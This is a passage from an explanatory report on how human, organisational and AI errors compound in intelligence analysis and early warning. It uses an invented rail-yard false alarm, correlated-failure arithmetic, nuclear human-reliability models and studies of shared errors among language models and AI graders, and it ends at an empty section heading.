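# How human and machine errors compound in intelligence analysis and early warning

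## What does it mean for human and machine errors to compound?

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements that officials and commanders can use. Early warning is the part of this work that looks for signs of a coming attack or crisis. *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* describes the traditional intelligence cycle as having five phases: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis, and dissemination. Sensors, databases and artificial intelligence (AI) models now do much of the work in the middle phases, while people direct them, read their output and approve the result. People and machines both make errors, and these errors compound when they affect one another, so that the whole system fails more often, or more confidently, than anyone would expect from examining each part separately.

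### A warning report on its way to a commander

In an invented case, a radar satellite passes over a rail yard near a disputed border and records sixty large vehicles, where the previous pass recorded eight. The vehicles are flood-relief lorries. Software matches the coordinates to a database that lists the yard as the depot of an armoured brigade, but the entry is four years old and the brigade has since moved away. An AI model uses the image and the database entry to give the scene a score of 0.87 for "preparation to deploy". An analyst who has argued for weeks that the brigade will move before winter takes the score as independent support for her view, although she based that view on the same database, and she drafts a warning. Her reviewer sees that the model and the analyst agree, tidies the wording and does not open the image. The commander reads only that the brigade is very likely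 preparing to deploy, and raises the alert level.

The satellite count was correct, and the model's score was reasonable for a brigade depot. The analyst and the reviewer did roughly what their jobs required. Explaining the false warning requires looking at the joint decision system, meaning the people, organisations, data and machines that together produce one judgement or decision. The US National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) described something close to it, a future "human–machine ecosystem" in which analysts would work with semi-autonomous AI agents. The survey distinguished the members that have agency, human or artificial, from the sensors and tools that serve them. A joint decision system includes all of these, as well as the employer's rules and records, because an old database entry can do as much damage as a bad decision.

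Errors compound when they interact in a way that makes the whole system's error larger, more likely or harder to notice. A team can do worse than its best member without any compounding. If it averages a good estimate with a poor one, for example, the result lies between them. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reports that teams of people and AI tend to do worse on judgement and decision tasks than the AI alone, but that finding by itself doesn't show whether their errors interacted. Showing that requires comparing the system's failures with those the same components would have produced if each had erred independently. If the analyst had worked from a different source, she and the model might have disagreed about the rail yard, and the disagreement would have given the reviewer a reason to open the image.

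### Three sources of bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in one person's judgement. The Swiss defence department (DDPS), in a handbook for intelligence work, describes such biases as generally unconscious errors that arise from the way people process information. Richards Heuer, whose study of the psychology of analysis the CIA published in 1999, connected them with heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to make judging easier. Heuristics are often useful, so *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni, 2026) distinguishes them, as ways of reducing complexity that need not mislead, from biases, which are systematic departures from some standard of good judgement. The analyst at the rail yard shows confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative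 hypotheses evaluation* gives this as a common example of bias among analysts.

An organisational bias is a systematic tendency that comes from an institution's incentives, routines, structure or doctrine. If an agency ends careers over missed attacks but tolerates needless alerts, its reviewers will let doubtful warnings through, whatever they privately think of the evidence. Replacing the reviewers would change little because the new ones would face the same incentives.

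Technologically mediated bias is a systematic distortion that enters through sensors, databases, models or interfaces. For example, a model trained on images that show armoured vehicles mostly in snow and lorries mostly in summer may label snow-covered lorries as armour. People chose those images, so a technical bias often has a human history. A separate term is still useful because the bias persists after the people who caused it have left, and it affects every user of the model at once.

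People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or overlook what it fails to flag, despite evidence to the contrary. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than human judgment. Both can occur in the same office, or even in the same analyst, who may rely on a model's vehicle counts but ignore its forecasts.

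### Random error, false alarms and missed warnings

Bias, unlike random error, has a direction. A sensor that places every vehicle two kilometres too far north is biased. One that scatters its readings two kilometres either way is noisy, and averaging many readings removes most of the scatter. Averaging the biased sensor's readings leaves the error in place and makes the wrong position look precise. A chain of reporting can turn noise into bias. If a clerk mistypes a unit's location, the slip is random, but everyone who later uses the record inherits the same error in the same direction.

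A warning system can fail by warning of an event that isn't real (a false alarm) or by failing to warn of one that is (a missed warning). Lowering the threshold for raising an alert usually reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms. The size of that increase depends on the base rate, which is how common an event is before anyone considers specific evidence. If an attack is in preparation on one day in a thousand, and a detector wrongly flags one quiet day in a hundred, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case it could catch.

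The same bias can produce a false alarm or a missed warning. Suppose the old database entry had listed the rail yard as a civilian freight depot, and the brigade had since moved in. The model would have given a low score, so the analyst would have had no alert to read and the reviewer no draft to review. In the original story, somebody photographs the lorries within days and exposes the false alarm. The missed warning leaves almost no trace until the brigade crosses the border, so organisations have much better records of their false alarms than of their missed warnings.

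### How errors interact

The table classifies compounding by how one error relates to another. This classification is the report's own synthesis of ideas that the literature mostly treats separately. The table's last row covers cases where the interaction between errors benefits the system.

| Interaction | How it works | What it looks like from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | One stage passes on an error and the next treats it as sound input | Each step follows properly from the step before |
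| Common cause | One source of error makes several seemingly separate checks fail together | Independent sources agree |
| Feedback loop | The system's output becomes its later input, so a bias can grow | Fresh data keep supporting the old judgement |
| Weakened check | One component checks less carefully because people assume another has done the work | The report has passed every review |
| Offsetting | One component's error pulls against another's | Disagreement, delay, or an ordinary correct result |

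The rail yard example includes a cascade, in which the stale entry led to a high score, the score led to a draft, and the draft led to an order. Uncertainty is often lost along the way. The model's score of 0.87 left some room for doubt, the draft used the phrase "very likely", and an alert level cannot include a probability. Layering is the same process over months or years. Analysts build new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward, until a guess is treated as background knowledge.

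The model and the analyst also relied on the same database entry, so their agreement was worth little more than one piece of evidence, though it looked like two. Checks that share a cause of error fail together more often than the product of their separate failure rates would predict. Intelligence services have long known one form of this problem as circular reporting, in which a single original source reappears through several channels and readers count it as corroboration. The defence is provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what was done to it along the way. With a good record, the reviewer could have seen that both opinions rested on the same entry.

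The feedback loop would start later, if engineers added the image of the yard to the model's training data under the analyst's label, "preparation to deploy". The next version of the model would then score crowded rail yards a little higher, giving the next analyst a little more machine support for the same mistake. The National Academies' survey described a loop of this kind as an advantage, because analysts would rate the information that the system found for them and the system would learn from their ratings what to recommend. It may well be an advantage, but an analyst who gives high ratings to whatever supports her view would receive more and more of it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the broader claim that language models amplify human bias, that the bias grows from one generation of models to the next, and that it passes back to the people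 who use them.

The weakened check here is the reviewer's approval, which is formally a second barrier against error. But he relied on the agreement between analyst and model, and the analyst may have drafted more boldly because she knew that somebody would review her work. Paper records rarely reveal this kind of weakness, since a signature looks the same after ten seconds of review as after an hour. One way to detect it is to place a seeded case, a test item with a known answer, in the normal workflow and see whether staff judge it correctly.

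Errors can also offset each other. If a model raises too many alarms and an analyst, after a run of them, starts discounting its scores by half, the two together may perform quite well. But both errors remain, so correcting only one can make the system worse. If engineers fix the model without telling the analyst, she will keep discounting its scores and the system will begin to miss real events. Designers can offset errors more safely by deliberately pairing components known to err in different directions, but this requires someone to measure those errors first.

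These categories overlap, and a real failure will usually involve several, but they are worth separating because the remedies differ. Better records of uncertainty help against a cascade but not against a reviewer who has stopped checking. Adding a second reviewer who uses the same database does not remove a common cause of error.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor to this idea comes from the study of accidents. *It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare, summarises the psychologist James Reason's distinction between two ways of explaining human error. The "person approach" blames the individual closest to the mistake, while the "system approach" considers all the conditions that contributed to it. Reason's "Swiss cheese" model takes the system approach. It depicts an organisation's defences as slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes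 in them line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors or violations by front-line staff. Others are latent failures, which may have existed long before the accident. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* lists poor management decisions and flawed technological design as examples of latent failures. The stale entry was also a latent failure.

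*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes Reason's picture as a chain-of-event model, along with the Domino model of the 1930s, and warns that the assumptions built into any accident model shape the analysis and therefore its results. Reason's picture shows defences as separate slices, so they look independent and the alignment of their holes looks like bad luck. At the rail yard, however, one fault made a hole in two slices at once, and because those two still looked solid, a hole opened in the third. Reason's idea of latent failures allows for this, since one management decision can weaken several barriers, but the picture alone does not explain why the holes should align.

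Human-factors research on automation supplied the second part. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out its basic terms in a 1997 paper on the "use, misuse, disuse, abuse" of automation. Work in that tradition found that an automated aid changes how people monitor, whom they hold responsible and whether they verify. People therefore check differently when they work with a machine than when they work without one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, applied this research to current policy through case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and argues that the most important dangers arise from friction between people and machines, even when the machines are highly autonomous.

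Intelligence services have treated bias more as a problem of the individual analyst. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* recounts that Sherman Kent, a founder of modern American analysis, worried about confirmation bias and groupthink, and that Heuer later catalogued the biases that could mislead an analyst. Heuer and others devised simple methods, now called structured analytic techniques, that analysts could apply to their own reasoning, and a 2004 US law made them mandatory. These techniques address the analyst's part of the system, so an analyst at the rail yard who applied one carefully would still have compared her hypotheses against a database that was wrong.

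Researchers have only recently proposed studying human and AI bias as a single problem. In *Beyond Isolation*, Von Felten (2025) argued that researchers mostly examine the two separately and so overlook what happens when a biased person uses a biased system. He calls the result "compound human-AI bias", a term meant to cover biases that reduce each other as well as those that amplify each other. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same term rather than "bias amplification" because biases may also interact in other ways.

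*Beyond Isolation*, a four-page position paper, illustrates its argument with one small example. Von Felten asked ChatGPT whether the political right was destroying democracy, then asked the same about the left. ChatGPT answered the first question with a list of criticisms followed by the opposing view, and answered the second by asking the user to explain the concern. He suggested that a user with confirmation bias might remember the criticisms and forget the rest. One pair of answers cannot establish that the model has a stable bias, and no user took part. He proposes five research steps, which begin with a catalogue of biases in AI-assisted work, continue through remedies and trials, and end with a full framework. Interactions are not studied until the fourth step, which is rather late if they decide whether a remedy works. For example, a treatment for automation bias that teaches analysts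 to doubt the model could do harm in an office that already doubts it too much.

### How other frameworks divide the problem

Most published frameworks sort biases by where they arise. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) gives the most detailed account. It starts with four human heuristics: judging by resemblance to a type, judging by what comes easily to mind, anchoring on a first value, and judging by feeling. It traces these through harmful actions at each stage of building and using an AI system to seven kinds of AI bias. For instance, a developer who uses the most readily available dataset ends up with a model that represents some groups poorly. Another of the paper's examples could also apply to a warning centre. A fraud analyst who examines some groups more closely than others will find more fraud among them, which confirms the analyst's initial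 suspicion and distorts the recorded base rate.

This map mainly traces effects that run from people to machines. The reverse appears when the system is used and an AI recommendation becomes the anchor for a human decision. Vakali and Tantalaki mention cascading effects and feedback loops but do not organise the map around them. Their concern is unfair treatment of social groups, which harms the people the system misjudges, whereas errors in warning may harm everyone. They base the map on a reading of the literature and leave experimental tests to later work.

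Kahn and colleagues use three tiers, the user, the technical design and the organisation, which correspond closely to the three sources of bias described above, but they apply them only to automation bias. A 2026 study by Huo, Yu and Ji in *BMC Psychology* is the closest to the subject of this report. They coded nine intelligence failures and built an "individual-technical-organizational" model from them. They report that biases occur throughout the process from perception to decision and form "chain reactions". They also report that digital technology strengthens these biases by overloading attention, fixing early impressions in place and making people process information less deeply.

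The study gives limited support to the view that the three sources act together. All nine cases were failures, so the coding cannot show how often the same mix of biases did no harm. The study also measured agreement between coders, which indicates that they applied the categories consistently, but not that the biases caused the failures. An earlier preprint, *Cognitive Biases in Intelligence Analysis*, covered ten cases and claimed that the proposed mix of training, technical and organisational measures "effectively mitigates" bias. The journal version only proposes the measures and leaves controlled tests to future work.

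The wider field is unsettled. In September 2025, Jacomuzzi and colleagues searched three databases for reviews of cognitive bias in work with AI and found ten that qualified, six of them about healthcare and none of them systematic. Six discussed bias in how people use AI, three discussed bias in algorithms, and only one discussed bias in data. The search left out the main computer-science libraries, so its results are a poor guide to how many experiments exist. Jacomuzzi and colleagues favour treating people and AI as one coupled system, but they present this as a proposition still to be tested. They point out that testing it would be difficult because over-reliance on a machine looks the same whether it comes from a person's mental shortcuts, the machine's air of authority, the layout of a screen, an employer's incentives or several of these together.

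## Why can several checks be worth little more than one?

An organisation can calculate how much over-reliance on a machine weakens its checks, even though the over-reliance may look the same whatever causes it. It needs to know how often each check fails and how often the checks fail together. Even a moderate overlap between their failures removes much of the benefit of a second check. The same arithmetic applies to a second report or a second AI model.

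### Two checks that both fail

If two checks fail on a given case with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p₁p₂. Otherwise, that probability also depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the failures, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide.

To derive the formula, score each check 1 when it fails and 0 when it works. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both fail, so the average of that product is the chance of a joint failure. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which gives:

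P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose an analyst and a reviewer would each let through 10% of all false reports. If their errors are independent, 1% of false reports pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The reviewer then stops only 45% of the false reports that the analyst lets through, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. His own failure rate is 10% in both cases, so his record alone would not show the difference.

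When two checks fail at different rates, the maximum possible ρ is below 1, because they cannot both fail more often than the better one fails. If one check fails 1% of the time and the other 20%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.2, and at that value the worse check fails every time the better one does. A correlation that looks mild may therefore be the worst possible. How often one check fails on cases where the other has already failed is often a clearer measure.

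### Averaging many judgements

Some judgements are estimates, such as the number of days a brigade needs to get ready. Suppose n analysts each make an estimate with variance σ², and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ² each, then divides by n²:

Var(average) = σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ]/n

Averaging ten analysts' estimates cuts the variance to 0.1σ² when ρ is 0, but only to 0.55σ² when ρ is 0.5. Dividing σ² by the second figure gives the number of independent analysts who would do equally well, which is about 1.8. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size, and its general formula is n/[1 + (n−1)ρ]. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand analysts do no better than two independent ones.

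The formula describes scatter only. As with the biased sensor, averaging does not reduce an error that all the analysts share.

### What a confirmation adds to an alarm

Suppose a model monitors 10,000 situations, of which 1% precede an attack. It raises an alarm in 90% of those and in 5% of the rest. An analyst reviews every alarm and confirms 90% of the real ones. The table compares an analyst who wrongly confirms 20% of the false alarms with one who wrongly confirms 80%.

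| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Analyst who confirms 20% of false alarms | 81 | 99 | 45% | 19 |
| Analyst who confirms 80% of false alarms | 81 | 396 | 17% | 19 |

The analyst who confirms 80% of false alarms makes the warning hardly more reliable than the model's alarm alone, and the office now misses nearly twice as many attacks. A commander who reads "confirmed by an analyst" cannot tell which kind of analyst confirmed it. An exercise that used only real attacks would not distinguish the two kinds either, because both confirm 90% of real attacks.

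Even a competent analyst can produce this poor result. Suppose he would wrongly see preparations in 20% of quiet cases if he worked alone, but does so in 80% of the quiet cases the model has flagged, because he reads the same database or trusts the score. He and the model then both err in 4% of quiet cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.34, enough to lower the share of alarms that are correct from 45% to 17%. For this reason, nuclear warning centres look for confirmation from a physically different kind of sensor.

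### Counting one report three times

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it isn't. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. A report with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

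Now suppose the same report arrives through three channels, and the analyst multiplies the odds by 10 each time. The odds become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. An improbable attack looks very likely, although the second and third copies added no evidence. Circular reporting causes this error in institutions.

Three independent reports of that strength would justify the 91%. Each later report should multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio given everything already counted. Once the original is counted, an exact copy is equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Many cases lie in between. If another office has its own linguist translate the same intercept, that removes some doubt about the translation but none about whether the speaker was lying. A ratio of 2 might be fair, which would raise the probability from 9% to about 17%.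 Choosing a sensible ratio takes judgement and knowledge of the report's provenance.

### How engineers estimate dependence

Nuclear engineers faced this problem early because a reactor's safety case multiplies many small probabilities together. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It gives each task in a sequence a basic error probability and raises that probability if the person failed the previous task. The size of the increase depends on which of five levels of dependence an assessor chooses, based on how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time.

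| Level of dependence | Chance of failing the next task after a failure | If k is 10% | If k is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five are versions of one formula, a + (1−a)k, where a is the degree of dependence: 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. When two tasks have the same failure rate, a equals the correlation ρ, so THERP's "high" level matches the analyst and reviewer above. Dependence matters most for good checks, as the last column shows. Even at the "low" level, a reviewer who normally errs once in a thousand cases errs about once in twenty after a colleague's error.

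The formulas are less exact than they look. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the 5%, 14.3% and 50% and recommended revising them as data came in, yet assessors have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate them on a simplified nuclear simulator, using students because professional operators rarely made mistakes on it. For eight pairs of actions, they compared how often both failed with how often the earlier one did, and the estimates of a ranged from 20% to 100%. But six of the eight estimates rest on a single trial in which both actions failed, and the basic error rate of 0.1% came from another method. The results suggest that one fixed level cannot suit every pair of tasks, but they are far too limited to provide replacement values.

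Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, add that THERP's levels do not cover the full range of dependence consistently. Dependence can also be negative, as when a person takes more care over a task after making a mistake on the previous one. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model in 2021, based on how the first failure changes the situation in which people act later. This approach suits an intelligence office better, because an analyst's mistaken draft changes what the reviewer sees.

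Engineers often analyze equipment failures with the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into independent ones and a share, β, that come from a cause common to the whole group. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page for reliability software, the main simplification is that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, and the calculation neglects the chance of several independent failures. If each unit fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, all units fail together about 0.1% of the time. If the units were fully independent, two would both fail 0.01% of the time, and three would all fail 0.0001% of the time. With a common cause, adding a third unit leaves the figure at about 0.1%. Similarly, a third analyst at the rail yard would have helped little if she had used the same database.

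### What one correlation leaves out

The correlation between the errors of different checks depends on the cases as well as the checks. Two analysts may rarely err together on routine troop movements but do so often when an enemy is deliberately hiding its preparations. Warning offices have data on many routine cases but few attacks, so they can seldom measure the correlation they most need.

With more than two checks, the average correlation between them is also not enough to show how well they work together. Suppose three checks review the same 100 cases, each fails on ten, and every pair fails together on four, which gives a pairwise correlation of 0.33. All three might fail on the same four cases, in which case a majority vote is wrong four times. Or each pair might share a different four cases, so that the three never all fail together but a majority vote is wrong twelve times. The failure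 rates and correlations are the same in both arrangements, but the first is better for a majority vote and the second is better when only one check has to work.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Research on shared errors in AI grew partly out of work on hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. They showed that this monoculture can do harm even without a shock. The usual worry had been about shocks, by analogy with farming, where a single crop does well until a disease arrives.

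In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluators or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm's ranking has the same mistakes as the first's, whereas its own evaluators would have made independent mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

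The result shows only that the harm can happen. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hiring also differs from warning because two firms want different people, while two checks are meant to examine the same claim. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) applies the idea to military command, arguing that common AI architectures reduce the variety of thinking needed to recognise deception and strategic surprise. The argument is plausible but theoretical, and the paper offers no measurements from a headquarters.

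Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured this problem in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail together no more often than independent ones would. The analyst and reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 would have a ratio of 5.5.

Bommasani and colleagues then trained sets of simple models on credit and census data, giving the models in each set either identical training examples or separate samples from the same source. Models trained on identical examples generally shared more failures, but average error rates were nearly the same, so an accuracy test would have missed the difference. Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch on one dataset shared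 more failures than models adapted from a common base model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspected that the base model's much broader training data had kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of the smaller dataset.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

An office that asks another company's large language model for a second opinion may get the same mistake again, because models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42%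 and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for models that failed the same legal question.

These percentages measure how often models agree when they are wrong, but not how often they are wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that overlap. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones by the effective-sample formula. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

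The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent models of the same quality would almost always have been right when unanimous. Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement and found that shared failures on hard items explained only a small part of the shortfall. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings, because the sample deliberately included many sentences over which people disagreed.

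Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers where the correct choice was known. Five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt, made up a panel of ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which gave the panel an effective size of 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The formula for two checks gives nearly the same result, about 7.4 times, for judges that are each wrong 8% of the time.

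Better models are still preferable. By the same formula, two of the leading judges would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with about 16% for two of the small open ones at their own error rates and correlation. The danger is in assuming that agreement between the leading models leaves a chance of error well under 1%.

Forecasting is closer to the work of a warning office. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 568 questions that events had settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that surprised everyone. Even so, an analyst who consulted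 all three models would have been misled by all three at once.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than it might seem. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on errors between models with the same maker or architecture, and in *Hidden Clones* (2026), related models outvoted a better model's correct answer on some questions about images. But Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. On rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between related and unrelated small models. On three of its four datasets, averaging 14 or 15 models barely reduced their bias. If their biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced the bias to about a quarter. None of these experiments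 identifies the cause, but overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning methods are obvious candidates.

Pairwise correlations also understate how often all the models fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), although a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among the models, and no method of choosing between their answers, could have got those 17 problems right.

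### When one model grades another

Organisations increasingly use one model to check another's work, and errors the two models share distort the grade. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. The grader, a better model, would get only ten wrong, with the same wrong answers as the first model. It marks those ten answers as correct and catches the other ten errors, so the first model appears to score 90% when it scored 80%.

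Kim and colleagues found this pattern when models graded other models' answers. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often by more if they came from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak grader may therefore reject a correction that an office needs.

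Statistics based on such grades can also mislead. Researchers comparing two systems may treat ten graders' votes on one question as ten separate pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, this method made one system look significantly better when a test that counted each question once did not. An agency that chose between two models on that basis could buy the wrong one and be too confident in its choice.

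### When a different judge helps

A less accurate judge can still improve a decision if their mistakes differ enough from the more accurate judge's. When both estimates are unbiased, the weaker one should get some weight whenever the correlation between their errors (ρ) is below the ratio of the stronger judge's typical error to the weaker judge's. If an analyst's errors are typically twice the size of a model's, she can help as long as the correlation is below 0.5, but she should not get half the weight. At a correlation of 0.2, a plain average has an error variance 45% higher than the model's alone, while giving the analyst one-seventh of the weight makes the variance about 9% lower than the model's alone.

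Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a fuller model of this problem for people and machines classifying the same images. It accounts for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence, since an analyst's "fairly sure" and an algorithm's 0.87 need translating before anyone can combine them. The aim is complementarity, which *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes as a person and an AI together doing better than either alone. Many experiments show only that people improve with AI help. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person could improve just by accepting all its answers.

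Adding models that make different errors can improve a panel, but it may not help if those models are much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. Combining six leading models with five open ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the general test, where the open models were far less accurate, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for three leading models from different companies. On a set of safety questions, where the two kinds of model were closer in accuracy, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Chen found that, at equal quality, a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model.

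A varied group of judges is more likely to include one who is right, but somebody still has to recognise the right answer. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Chen tried several automatic methods of picking the right model for each question, and they did almost no better than always using the best one. Disagreement is more useful when a person can go back to the evidence, as the reviewer at the rail yard could have done.

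## What happens when a biased person meets a biased model?

Seeing a model's answer makes it harder for a person to go back to the evidence, because the answer affects what he looks for and how he interprets what he finds. If he already has a bias, the model's advice may strengthen, correct or replace it. Most studies have been of single decisions, in which a person sees the advice once and then commits to an answer. There is better evidence that a model can correct or replace a person's bias than that the two biases multiply.

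### How advice changes a judgement

Anchoring is the pull that an initial number exerts on later estimates. Psychologists measure the pull of advice with a simple ratio:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst at the rail yard thinks the brigade needs 20 days to get ready, and a model estimates 10. If she settles on 15, she has moved halfway to the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its answer.

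If the model is as accurate as the analyst and their errors are independent, the best estimate gives each a weight of 0.5, so moving towards advice is not an error in itself. People usually give advice less weight than that, about 0.3 on average, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Anchoring does harm when people give bad advice nearly as much weight as good advice.

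Advice also changes how people search. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on safety engineering, considers an engineer who receives a list of hazards drafted by AI. The engineer can check the items on the list or look for missing ones. Checking has a clear end and shows progress, while searching may turn up nothing. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60–70% of their effort on checking, but offers no measurements. The list also influences what the engineer counts as a hazard. For a robot that helps elderly people at home, an AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit how people with dementia behave around the robot. An engineer who starts from that list will find it harder to think of what it left out.

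A model's advice can also affect how an analyst interprets ambiguous evidence. A long shape under a tarpaulin could be a crane or a gun barrel. An analyst who has just read a score of 0.87 for "preparation to deploy" is more likely to see a gun barrel, and she may then treat the barrel as further support for the score. If she does, she counts the score twice, because it has already influenced her reading of the image.

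People tend to accept advice they expected and look for faults in advice they didn't. Siddique describes a related problem among engineers, who will keep a hazard they found if the AI also found it, but may doubt themselves and drop it if the AI missed it. Siddique argues that these effects multiply. If the framing of the AI's list, the time spent checking it and self-doubt each left a reviewer 80% as likely to report a hazard the AI missed, together they would leave him 51% as likely.

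### Wrong advice and missing advice

Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing what it did not flag is an error of omission. The model in the earlier example, which monitors 10,000 situations, raised an alarm for 90 of 100 coming attacks. An analyst who confirms one of its false alarms makes an error of commission. The other ten attacks produce no alarm, so an analyst who opens only alarms will miss them all. If he used to find half of such attacks through his own reading, and stops once the office adopts the model, the office will miss five attacks it would once have caught.

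Errors of omission matter a great deal in warning, but most experiments measure only errors of commission. Participants usually answer a question, see some advice and may then change their answer. Researchers can then tell whether wrong advice changed a right answer. To measure omissions, they would have to let people search for themselves and record what they overlooked. Teaching analysts to doubt alarms will not reduce omissions, and it could increase them by taking time away from analysts' own reading.

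### How often people follow wrong advice

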